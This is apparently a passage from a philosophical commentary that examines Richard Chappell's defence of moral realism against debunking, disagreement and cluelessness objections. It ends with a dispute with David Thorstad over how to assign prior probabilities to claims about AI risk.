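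The claim strikes Neora as true in itself, just as "pain is bad" strikes most people, so she isn't relying on a witness. Chappell would have to say that most people are right about what is credible in itself and that she is wrong. This reply is consistent and may be correct, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that people can recognise which claims are credible. It also oddly implies that if the existence of a god really were credible in itself, as some theologians have thought, Neora could reasonably keep her belief after hearing about the designers.

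Chappell's best reply is that the principle rules out too much. Korman and Locke admit that it causes trouble for beliefs about the future. Future sunsets don't explain why anyone now believes that the sun will set in the west, so if that belief is about the future, we should suspend it under their principle. To avoid this, they need an account of what beliefs are about on which such beliefs aren't about the future, and they had not yet developed one.

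Lutz proposes a principle that avoids this problem by requiring a direct explanatory link only for knowledge that we don't infer from other knowledge. We infer tomorrow's sunset from past ones, so no direct link is needed. But we also rely on the belief that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, and we can't infer that from past experience without circular reasoning. If facts about what is reasonable explain nothing, Lutz's principle seems to rule out knowing this too, unless it is true simply because of our concepts.

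A similar worry applies to Korman and Locke's principle itself, which is a claim about what people ought to believe. In his 2015 post, Chappell argued that a debunking principle of this type undermines itself, because truths about what we ought to believe have no more influence on our beliefs than moral truths do. Someone who thinks rationality is a natural phenomenon could escape this argument, but a realist about rationality has good reason to reject the principle, even if she can't say exactly where Neora went wrong.

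Chappell could also say of this principle what he said of Street's, that we are surer that torture is wrong than that the principle is true. G. E. Moore argued in this way when he said he was surer that he had hands than that any sceptical argument was sound. The reply is reasonable, but intuitions also support Korman and Locke's principle, including the intuition about Neora. Moore's argument works best when we have another explanation of the cases that made the principle attractive, and Chappell's explanation of Jack's case is more convincing than his explanation of Neora's.

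### Does Street's own view do any better?

Chappell argues that Street's constructivism, which implies that a coherent Caligula ought to torture, is self-defeating. Suppose a realist believes that she ought not to torture even if she came to have Caligula's values, and this belief survives all the scrutiny that her present values allow. Constructivism then implies that her belief is true, but it also implies that she ought to torture if she came to have those values.

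Street could avoid the contradiction by showing that no realist's outlook is fully consistent, and she accepts that she is committed to this claim. Chappell thinks she can't show this, because realism is coherent even if it is false.

William FitzPatrick suggested to Chappell another reply for constructivists, which is that people's considered judgments settle only what they ought to do in their actual, present circumstances. The realist's belief about what she ought to do if she had different values would then not make itself true. Chappell answers that constructivists could not then explain what makes claims about other circumstances true. If they said their theory was objectively true of those circumstances, Street's arguments against objective moral truths would apply to them too.

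Constructivists could also say, without contradiction, that the two claims are true relative to different outlooks. Relative to the realist's present values, she ought not to torture in that situation, but relative to the values she would have in it, she ought to. Constructivism itself would then have to be true relative to the realist's outlook, and Street would again have to show that a consistent realist is impossible. So Chappell hasn't refuted every form of constructivism, but Street's claim would be very difficult to prove.

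Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, also attacks Street's position. Street's explanation of reliability covers a woman's judgments about her own reasons because, on Street's view, those judgments help to make themselves true. The explanation doesn't extend to her judgments about her neighbour's reasons, because those reasons depend on the neighbour's values. Constructivism is also a claim about what reasons depend on, and Berker asks how likely it is that Street has found the right one among the many conceivable ways people's attitudes could determine their reasons.

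Street answers that anybody could arrive at constructivism, whatever they valued. Berker doubts it. He discusses Street's example of Beth, who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and also to live a long life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, which would kill her. Street says that the more deeply held judgment takes priority, and that depth depends on how strongly Beth holds a judgment and how central it is to her outlook. But people who fully understand what a reason is could disagree about how to combine strength and centrality.

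Sepielli had said that Street's theory meets her own demand for an explanation of reliability. If Berker is right, it doesn't. Berker thinks the usual explanation of eyesight, which Street concedes is ultimately circular, has a problem too. He compares it to a book of unknown origin that contains a story about how carefully people checked such books for accuracy. The story gives us no reason to trust the book. Berker suspects there may be no satisfying way to defend our most basic faculties.

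This evens things up between Chappell and Street, but a sceptic could take it as bad news for both of them.

### Is induction a fair comparison?

Chappell defended his comparison between ethics and induction against Peter Wildeford in *Debate* (2025), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether morality is objective.

Wildeford argued that reasoning has a built-in goal, accurate beliefs, but that morality has none, so we have to ask by what standard something is good. Chappell replied with a version of the "grue" puzzle. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. People who expect future emeralds to be grue want accurate beliefs as much as anyone, so the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which expectation is reasonable. Chappell said that even if emeralds found after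 2030 turned out to be blue, it would have been unreasonable in 2025 to expect that.

Wildeford called this "a highly effective reply". He accepted that what is reasonable is also relative to a goal, but said that everybody shares that goal. He later added that nobody can argue about anything without standards of reasoning, whereas we can easily describe people with a completely different morality.

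Chappell's argument about goals is stronger than Wildeford's. Wildeford is right that we can't do without some standards of reasoning, but that doesn't show that ours are correct, and people who project grue have standards too. But the comparison supports moral knowledge less than it might seem to. In this exchange Chappell was mainly arguing that there are real questions about what is reasonable or good, and he said he had more sympathy for the view that we can't know the answers than for the view that there is nothing to ask, most of which a moral sceptic could accept.

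Another participant in the debate complained that Chappell's starting points were "just vibes". Chappell replied that everyone has fundamental assumptions and that no argument is beyond dispute. A critic would have to make disputable claims of their own to show that his assumptions were mistaken.

### Could the aliens say the same?

An alien who thinks pain is good could use this defence as easily as he could use Parfit's clock example. He could say that a fitting mind takes pain to be good, and that he was lucky to be born with one. He could add that he is surer of this than of any sceptical principle.

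Chappell accepts this. He thinks the alien's view has the same structure as the correct view and is wrong only in its substance. When a reader of his 2015 post objected that circular defences would let in "completely insane views", he had already said it might just be a brute fact that some starting points are more rational than others.

So the defence can't be evidence that human morality is correct, because people with dreadful moral views could use it too. It shows that if pain is bad and our minds are fitting, we can know that pain is bad. We have to think about pain to decide whether those conditions hold.

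Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a further difficulty. Two communities might use "ought" for different standards, and each might know what its own standard requires. If the aliens are like this, they aren't mistaken about what we call badness. Clarke-Doane argues that somebody who knew both sets of facts would still have to decide which standard to follow. Chappell's answer to Wildeford, that the most important disagreements are about which standards are "really warranted", would apply here too. Clarke-Doane would expect the aliens to have their own version of "warranted". A realist can insist that only one of these standards has real authority, but can't tell which from the facts about how each community uses its words.

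The alien also causes trouble for the argument from the brain in a vat. Chappell finds it implausible that the brain's beliefs are unjustified, since it has reasoned as well as anyone could and can't tell that it is in a vat. The alien may have reasoned just as well and can't tell that his starting point is wrong, yet Chappell says his moral beliefs are unjustified. The two verdicts are consistent, because the alien's mind differs from ours and the brain's does not. But anyone who sympathised with the brain because it had done nothing wrong may feel the same about the alien. Chappell can reply that few people feel this way about the man who takes past sunrises as evidence that the sun won't rise tomorrow, however consistent he is.

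## Should disagreement shake our confidence, in ethics and about the far future?

The aliens who love pain are imaginary. Parfit thought it would matter a great deal if such beings existed, or if many humans agreed with them after thinking as carefully as anyone can, but Chappell thinks it would make almost no difference.

### Thermometers and aliens

Suppose a woman's thermometer reads 20 degrees and her neighbour's, hanging on the same wall, reads 25. At least one is faulty, and it may be hers. She would have no reason to worry if she had only imagined the neighbour's reading. Chappell thinks many disagreements between people are like the one between the two thermometers. When two accountants add up the same column and get different totals, each learns that she may have made a mistake, because the other usually gets the answer she would get herself if she added correctly. Chappell calls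 a disagreement non-ideal when it arises only because one person has made a mistake.

In an ideal disagreement, both sides reason without error and differ because they started from different assumptions. Chappell supposes that both are logically omniscient, so each knows that she has made no mistakes in reasoning. An alien who says that pain is good then gives a human no reason to recheck her reasoning, since he would have said it however well she had reasoned. He does show her a consistent outlook that she can't refute without relying on her own assumptions, but a philosopher playing devil's advocate could have shown her the same thing.

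Parfit described our method in ethics as believing what seems self-evident after careful reflection. Real aliens would have troubled him, and Chappell suggests the reason may be that they could be using the same method. Suppose one billion humans find it self-evident that pain is bad and nine billion aliens find it self-evident that pain is good. If the humans are right, the method gives the right answer only 10 per cent of the time. If a plague then killed all the aliens, it would give the right answer every time, although no human had changed how she thought.

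Chappell finds it absurd that the reliability of our moral thinking should depend on who else exists. He counts people's starting beliefs as part of their method, so humans and aliens use different methods, and we should assess each separately. The philosophers Ashley Atkins and Sarah McGrath suggested to him that Parfit's idea would be more plausible if it covered only humans. Chappell thinks the same objection applies, since human dissenters don't change how well anyone else thinks either.

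Parfit replied in the third volume of *On What Matters* (p. 290), "This is not, I believe, true." He then only restated his view that actual disagreement is a much stronger challenge, so Chappell asked his blog's readers for an argument. In 2018 a commenter called Angra gave him one. Angra argued that if humans who reason well still disagree deeply, many of them must have started from false moral assumptions. Since we are human too, we have no special reason to think our own starting points are among the true ones, and reasoning from them can't give us such a reason. Disagreement with aliens would be evidence that evolution often gives intelligent species the wrong values.

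Chappell answered that this makes disagreement matter only when the other party came about the same way we did. If a freak of physics produced a man who loved pain, his opinion would not be evidence about human reliability. Angra welcomed this result, I think rightly, because the man's errors would reflect an origin we don't share. Chappell also said that Street's lottery argument raises the same worry without any actual disagreement. Angra replied that actual disagreement would add to the evidence.

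Whether the argument works depends on whether people may rely on their own opinions when answering it. Suppose careful humans split evenly over whether pain is bad. Half of them are wrong, so a woman who ignores her own opinion has a 50 per cent chance of being in the right half. But if she starts out 80 per cent confident that pain is bad, she should be 80 per cent confident that her half is right. The split doesn't lower that figure, since people would have divided in the same way whether pain was bad or not. Angra denied that people can use their own opinions this way, but Chappell's whole defence of realism depends on their being able to.

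Angra's argument is stronger on questions where people have little basis for a view beyond a general trust in human intuition, such as, perhaps, whether it is good to bring more happy people into existence. If careful people are evenly split on that question, human intuition is right about it no more than half the time, and someone with only a faint intuition should not rely on that intuition.

Chappell's analysis offers only limited reassurance about real moral disputes. Nobody is logically omniscient, so two people arguing about abortion can't tell whether their disagreement is ideal. Until they can, each should treat the other's view as evidence that their own may be mistaken.

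### Cluelessness about the far future

Chappell's chapter does not discuss the long-term future, but he applied the same reasoning to it in a post, *Hard Questions Aren't Hopeless: Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*. He wrote the post during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (17 to 23 August 2026).

Cluelessness is the claim that nobody can reasonably judge which actions have better consequences overall once we count the far future. Saving a child's life affects who will be born for thousands of years, and nobody knows whether those people will do more good than harm. Chappell had already answered the philosopher James Lenman's older version of this worry. He argued that if we have no idea what the distant effects will be, they give us no reason for or against saving the child, so the value of the child's life decides the matter.

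This reply is less convincing when there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Chappell mentions the suggestion that clearing forests for factory farms might reduce suffering overall, because fewer insects would live there. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that all our choices are like this. The argument has three premises and concerns expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

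1. To be justified in preferring one action to another for its overall consequences, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It isn't enough that the action looks good by a rule of thumb.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting this idealised self to rank either action higher, or to rank them equally. Any precise figure we picked would be arbitrary.
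3. Our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. We can picture some outcomes only vaguely, such as civilisation after space colonisation, and we haven't thought of others at all.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the grounds that it does more good overall. People can still have other reasons to act, and DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion. But they can't assume that the consequences they haven't thought of cancel out, because they have some conflicting information about those consequences.

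### Chappell's reply

Chappell agrees that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, and says he is often unsure himself. But someone may be able to reasonably answer a hard question by looking into it further, whereas cluelessness implies that, realistically, nobody could. DiGiovanni allows that people with far more evidence and better theories might be able to compare some actions, but thinks such evidence and theories would be very hard to get.

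Chappell mainly disputes the second premise. He thinks the complaint about arbitrary figures confuses how to arrive at a probability with which probability the evidence supports. A doctor may be unable to explain why she puts a patient's chance of recovery at 70 per cent rather than 60, but 70 may still be right. Chappell adds that philosophy has no general method that reliably produces true answers. If we could believe only what such a method gave us, we would have to give up our philosophical beliefs too.

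He also argues, as he did against Street, that we can be more confident that the conclusion is false than that the premises are true. We can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would make things worse, and he thinks anyone who loses sight of this has "gone badly awry". Doubts about each premise also add up, so someone who was 80 per cent sure of each of DiGiovanni's three premises, and thought them independent, would be only about 51 per cent sure that all three were true.

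DiGiovanni replies that nobody can directly perceive which action has better consequences overall. That depends on all the particular consequences, which are too numerous and interact in too many ways for anyone to trust a feeling about the total. I take this to be the central difference from the case of pain, where a realist can say that the claim merits belief in its own right.

Chappell disputes the first premise with an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two bags each contain a holiday ticket, one for the Alps and one for the beach, and nobody can see which is which. The holidays are good in such different ways that neither is better, and adding $20 to either wouldn't make it better than the other. One bag is known to contain $20 as well. A person choosing between the bags should plainly take that one, even knowing that they couldn't rank the two options after looking inside. So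 an option can be better given what the chooser knows, even if a better-informed person would not prefer it.

Jim Buhler, who argued with Chappell in the comments, pointed out that an idealised person need not have more information, which answers the example of the bags. DiGiovanni's idealised self reasons better than we do but has the same evidence, and someone who reasoned perfectly without seeing into the bags would also take the one with the $20.

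Finally, Chappell suggests that an action's visible value is some guide to its long-run value. Saving lives and making people more capable should be more likely to do good than harm later on, although with exceptions. Buhler replied that this is only one consideration among many, and that Chappell himself doesn't follow it everywhere. Humans currently cause enormous suffering to farmed animals, which probably outweighs humans' effect on their own welfare, yet Chappell doesn't want humans to die out.

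### Anti-Richard

Buhler also imagined an "Anti-Richard", who has considered the same questions as Chappell and thinks that starting a nuclear war would be good overall. He thinks the survivors might be more peaceful and resilient, or humans might die out and aliens with better values might take their place. Anti-Richard finds Chappell's view as incredible as Chappell finds his. Buhler asked why anybody, including Chappell, should trust one of them more than the other, or either of them more than a coin flip.

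Chappell answered that this was "asking for a procedural answer to a substantive question". No neutral test favours him over Anti-Richard, just as none favours induction over its opposite or the view that suffering is bad over the view that it is good. People have to judge which side's claims are more credible. If that isn't allowed, he said, radical scepticism soon follows.

Anti-Richard plays the same role here as the alien who loves pain. But Buhler denied that suspending judgment about nuclear war would commit anyone to suspending judgment about everything. Hardly anyone would disagree with Chappell that jumping off a cliff would probably be fatal, because evolution has selected against people who thought otherwise. That gives us a reason to trust him about cliffs, but evolution has never selected against people for being wrong about the effects of nuclear war over the rest of time. Buhler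 thought a weaker version of the cliff argument might even support the belief that suffering is bad.

Buhler's *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* (2025) had already set out this argument in more detail. It targets longtermists, who try to make the long-term future go better. Their beliefs about how to do so depend on judgment calls, by which he means intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. To decide whether preventing human extinction is good, for example, they have to judge whether humans will stop farming animals in miserable conditions, whether digital minds could suffer, and whether another civilisation would replace ours. Since there has been no evolutionary pressure to get such questions right, Buhler concludes that longtermists should have no firm view about which actions their theory recommends.

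Longtermists might say that their intuitions must come from somewhere. Buhler suggests that people who were optimistic about humanity's future may have been keener to survive and have children, whether or not they were right. In a second post that month, *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (2025), he asked whether we should trust the judgments behind the hope that humanity can have a bigger and better future. One commenter on the first post questioned whether beliefs need a reliable source, since seeming true may be enough to justify them. Buhler acknowledged that he had assumed they need one.

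### Are forecasts like basic moral beliefs?

Chappell can answer Buhler with his view that a belief's origins don't by themselves undermine it. Even if evolution didn't select for accuracy about the far future, there may be good reasons for a particular forecast, and whether the forecast is justified depends on those reasons.

On Parfit's view, reflection is enough to show that pain is bad, because this could not have been otherwise. But whether the survivors of a nuclear war would build a better world is contingent, so reflection alone cannot settle it and a forecast needs evidence. A person can therefore be entitled to trust her belief that pain is bad without being entitled to trust her forecasts.

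On the fittingness view, too, the expected reliability of a forecast depends on which possible worlds are likely, while that of a basic moral belief doesn't. Suppose a forecaster is disposed to say, on evidence like ours, that nuclear war would make the world worse overall. If the objective probability that she is right, given that evidence, is 70 per cent, then the expected reliability of her disposition is also 70 per cent. So Chappell needs his controversial objective probabilities here. He may be right that a correct figure exists, but that doesn't give anyone much reason to think their own estimate is close to it.

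Chappell compares his claim about visible and long-run value to induction, which is also contingent and which nearly everyone accepts. But induction relies on a record of past outcomes. The doctor has seen whether many past patients recovered, and historians know what happened in the decades after many wars. Nobody has seen how anything turns out over a million years. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive comparisons where people understand the causes well and have succeeded in similar cases before. This standard gives a principled reason to trust doctors and distrust forecasts about the rest of time, so it doesn't lead to general scepticism.

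It may still prove too much in philosophy, where no method has a comparable record. DiGiovanni's first two premises are philosophical claims, and DiGiovanni admits to being relatively confused about the first and part of the second. That is a reason to doubt the conclusion, especially since the conclusion covers every pair of actions. But Chappell's example of nuclear war is weaker than it looks, because much of our certainty that such a war would be terrible comes from the deaths it would cause in the near future, which DiGiovanni and Buhler don't dispute. Buhler suggested that people wrongly extend this certainty to the war's consequences as a whole.

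James Aitchison, another participant in the discussion, proposed separating a reason to act from a verdict on the act's overall effect. On his view, good evidence that a malaria charity saves children gives people a reason to support it, even if they can't say whether supporting it improves the world in total. This preserves much of what Chappell wants in practice, but not his claim that people can reasonably judge the total effect.

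### Who has to justify their estimates about AI?

Chappell had a related dispute with David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticises longtermism. It began with Chappell's post *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, which argued that an unlikely hypothesis can matter if enough depends on it. For example, a 1 per cent chance of saving a million lives has the same expected value as saving ten thousand for certain.

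One such hypothesis is the "time of perils", according to which humanity is in great danger now but will be very safe for a very long time if it survives the next few centuries. Longtermists often rely on it when they argue that preventing a catastrophe, such as one caused by AI, is enormously valuable. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent a century, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average, and surviving this century would be much less valuable.

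Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objected to giving strong claims about the future a probability like 1 per cent without substantial new evidence. Among these he includes the claim that AI poses a significant near-term threat to humanity's survival, and that people can do something about it. He argues that one could make countless strong claims about the distant future, and that most must be very improbable because they can't all be true. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks that strong claims about the future start with a trivial probability, and that anyone who wants to raise it must supply the argument.

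Someone cross-posted this essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, and Chappell replied in the comments. He said that the 1 per cent only illustrated how expected value works. He also disagreed with Thorstad about which claims were implausible to begin with. Thorstad had found it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent AI might make humanity radically safer, which Chappell called a failure of imagination. He argued that it was "just stacking the deck" for either of them to assume that his own priors were justified by default while the other's needed extensive argument. In his view, whoever wanted to change the other's mind had to offer him a reason.

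Chappell can say this and still defend default trust in our moral beliefs, though the two may seem at odds. They are consistent if default trust concerns what a person may go on believing and the remark to Thorstad concerns how to persuade someone else. Chappell claims only that a realist may keep her view even though she can't persuade the alien. Thorstad may likewise keep his low estimates until he meets a good argument against them. On the fittingness view, however, keeping an estimate doesn't make it reasonable, and one of the two men may have better priors.

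On the chapter's account of disagreement, both have reason to be more cautious than this. Neither is logically omniscient, and they share most of their standards of evidence, so each should treat the other's estimate as a sign that he may have made a mistake. They can also look for evidence. In other comments, Chappell distinguishes predicting superintelligence from giving it a credible chance, meaning more than 1 per cent. He thinks it is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress in AI, and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. Such evidence can move people who began far apart, though to reach even odds, someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence that is about a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. No observation could similarly move a human and an alien who disagree about whether pain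 is bad.
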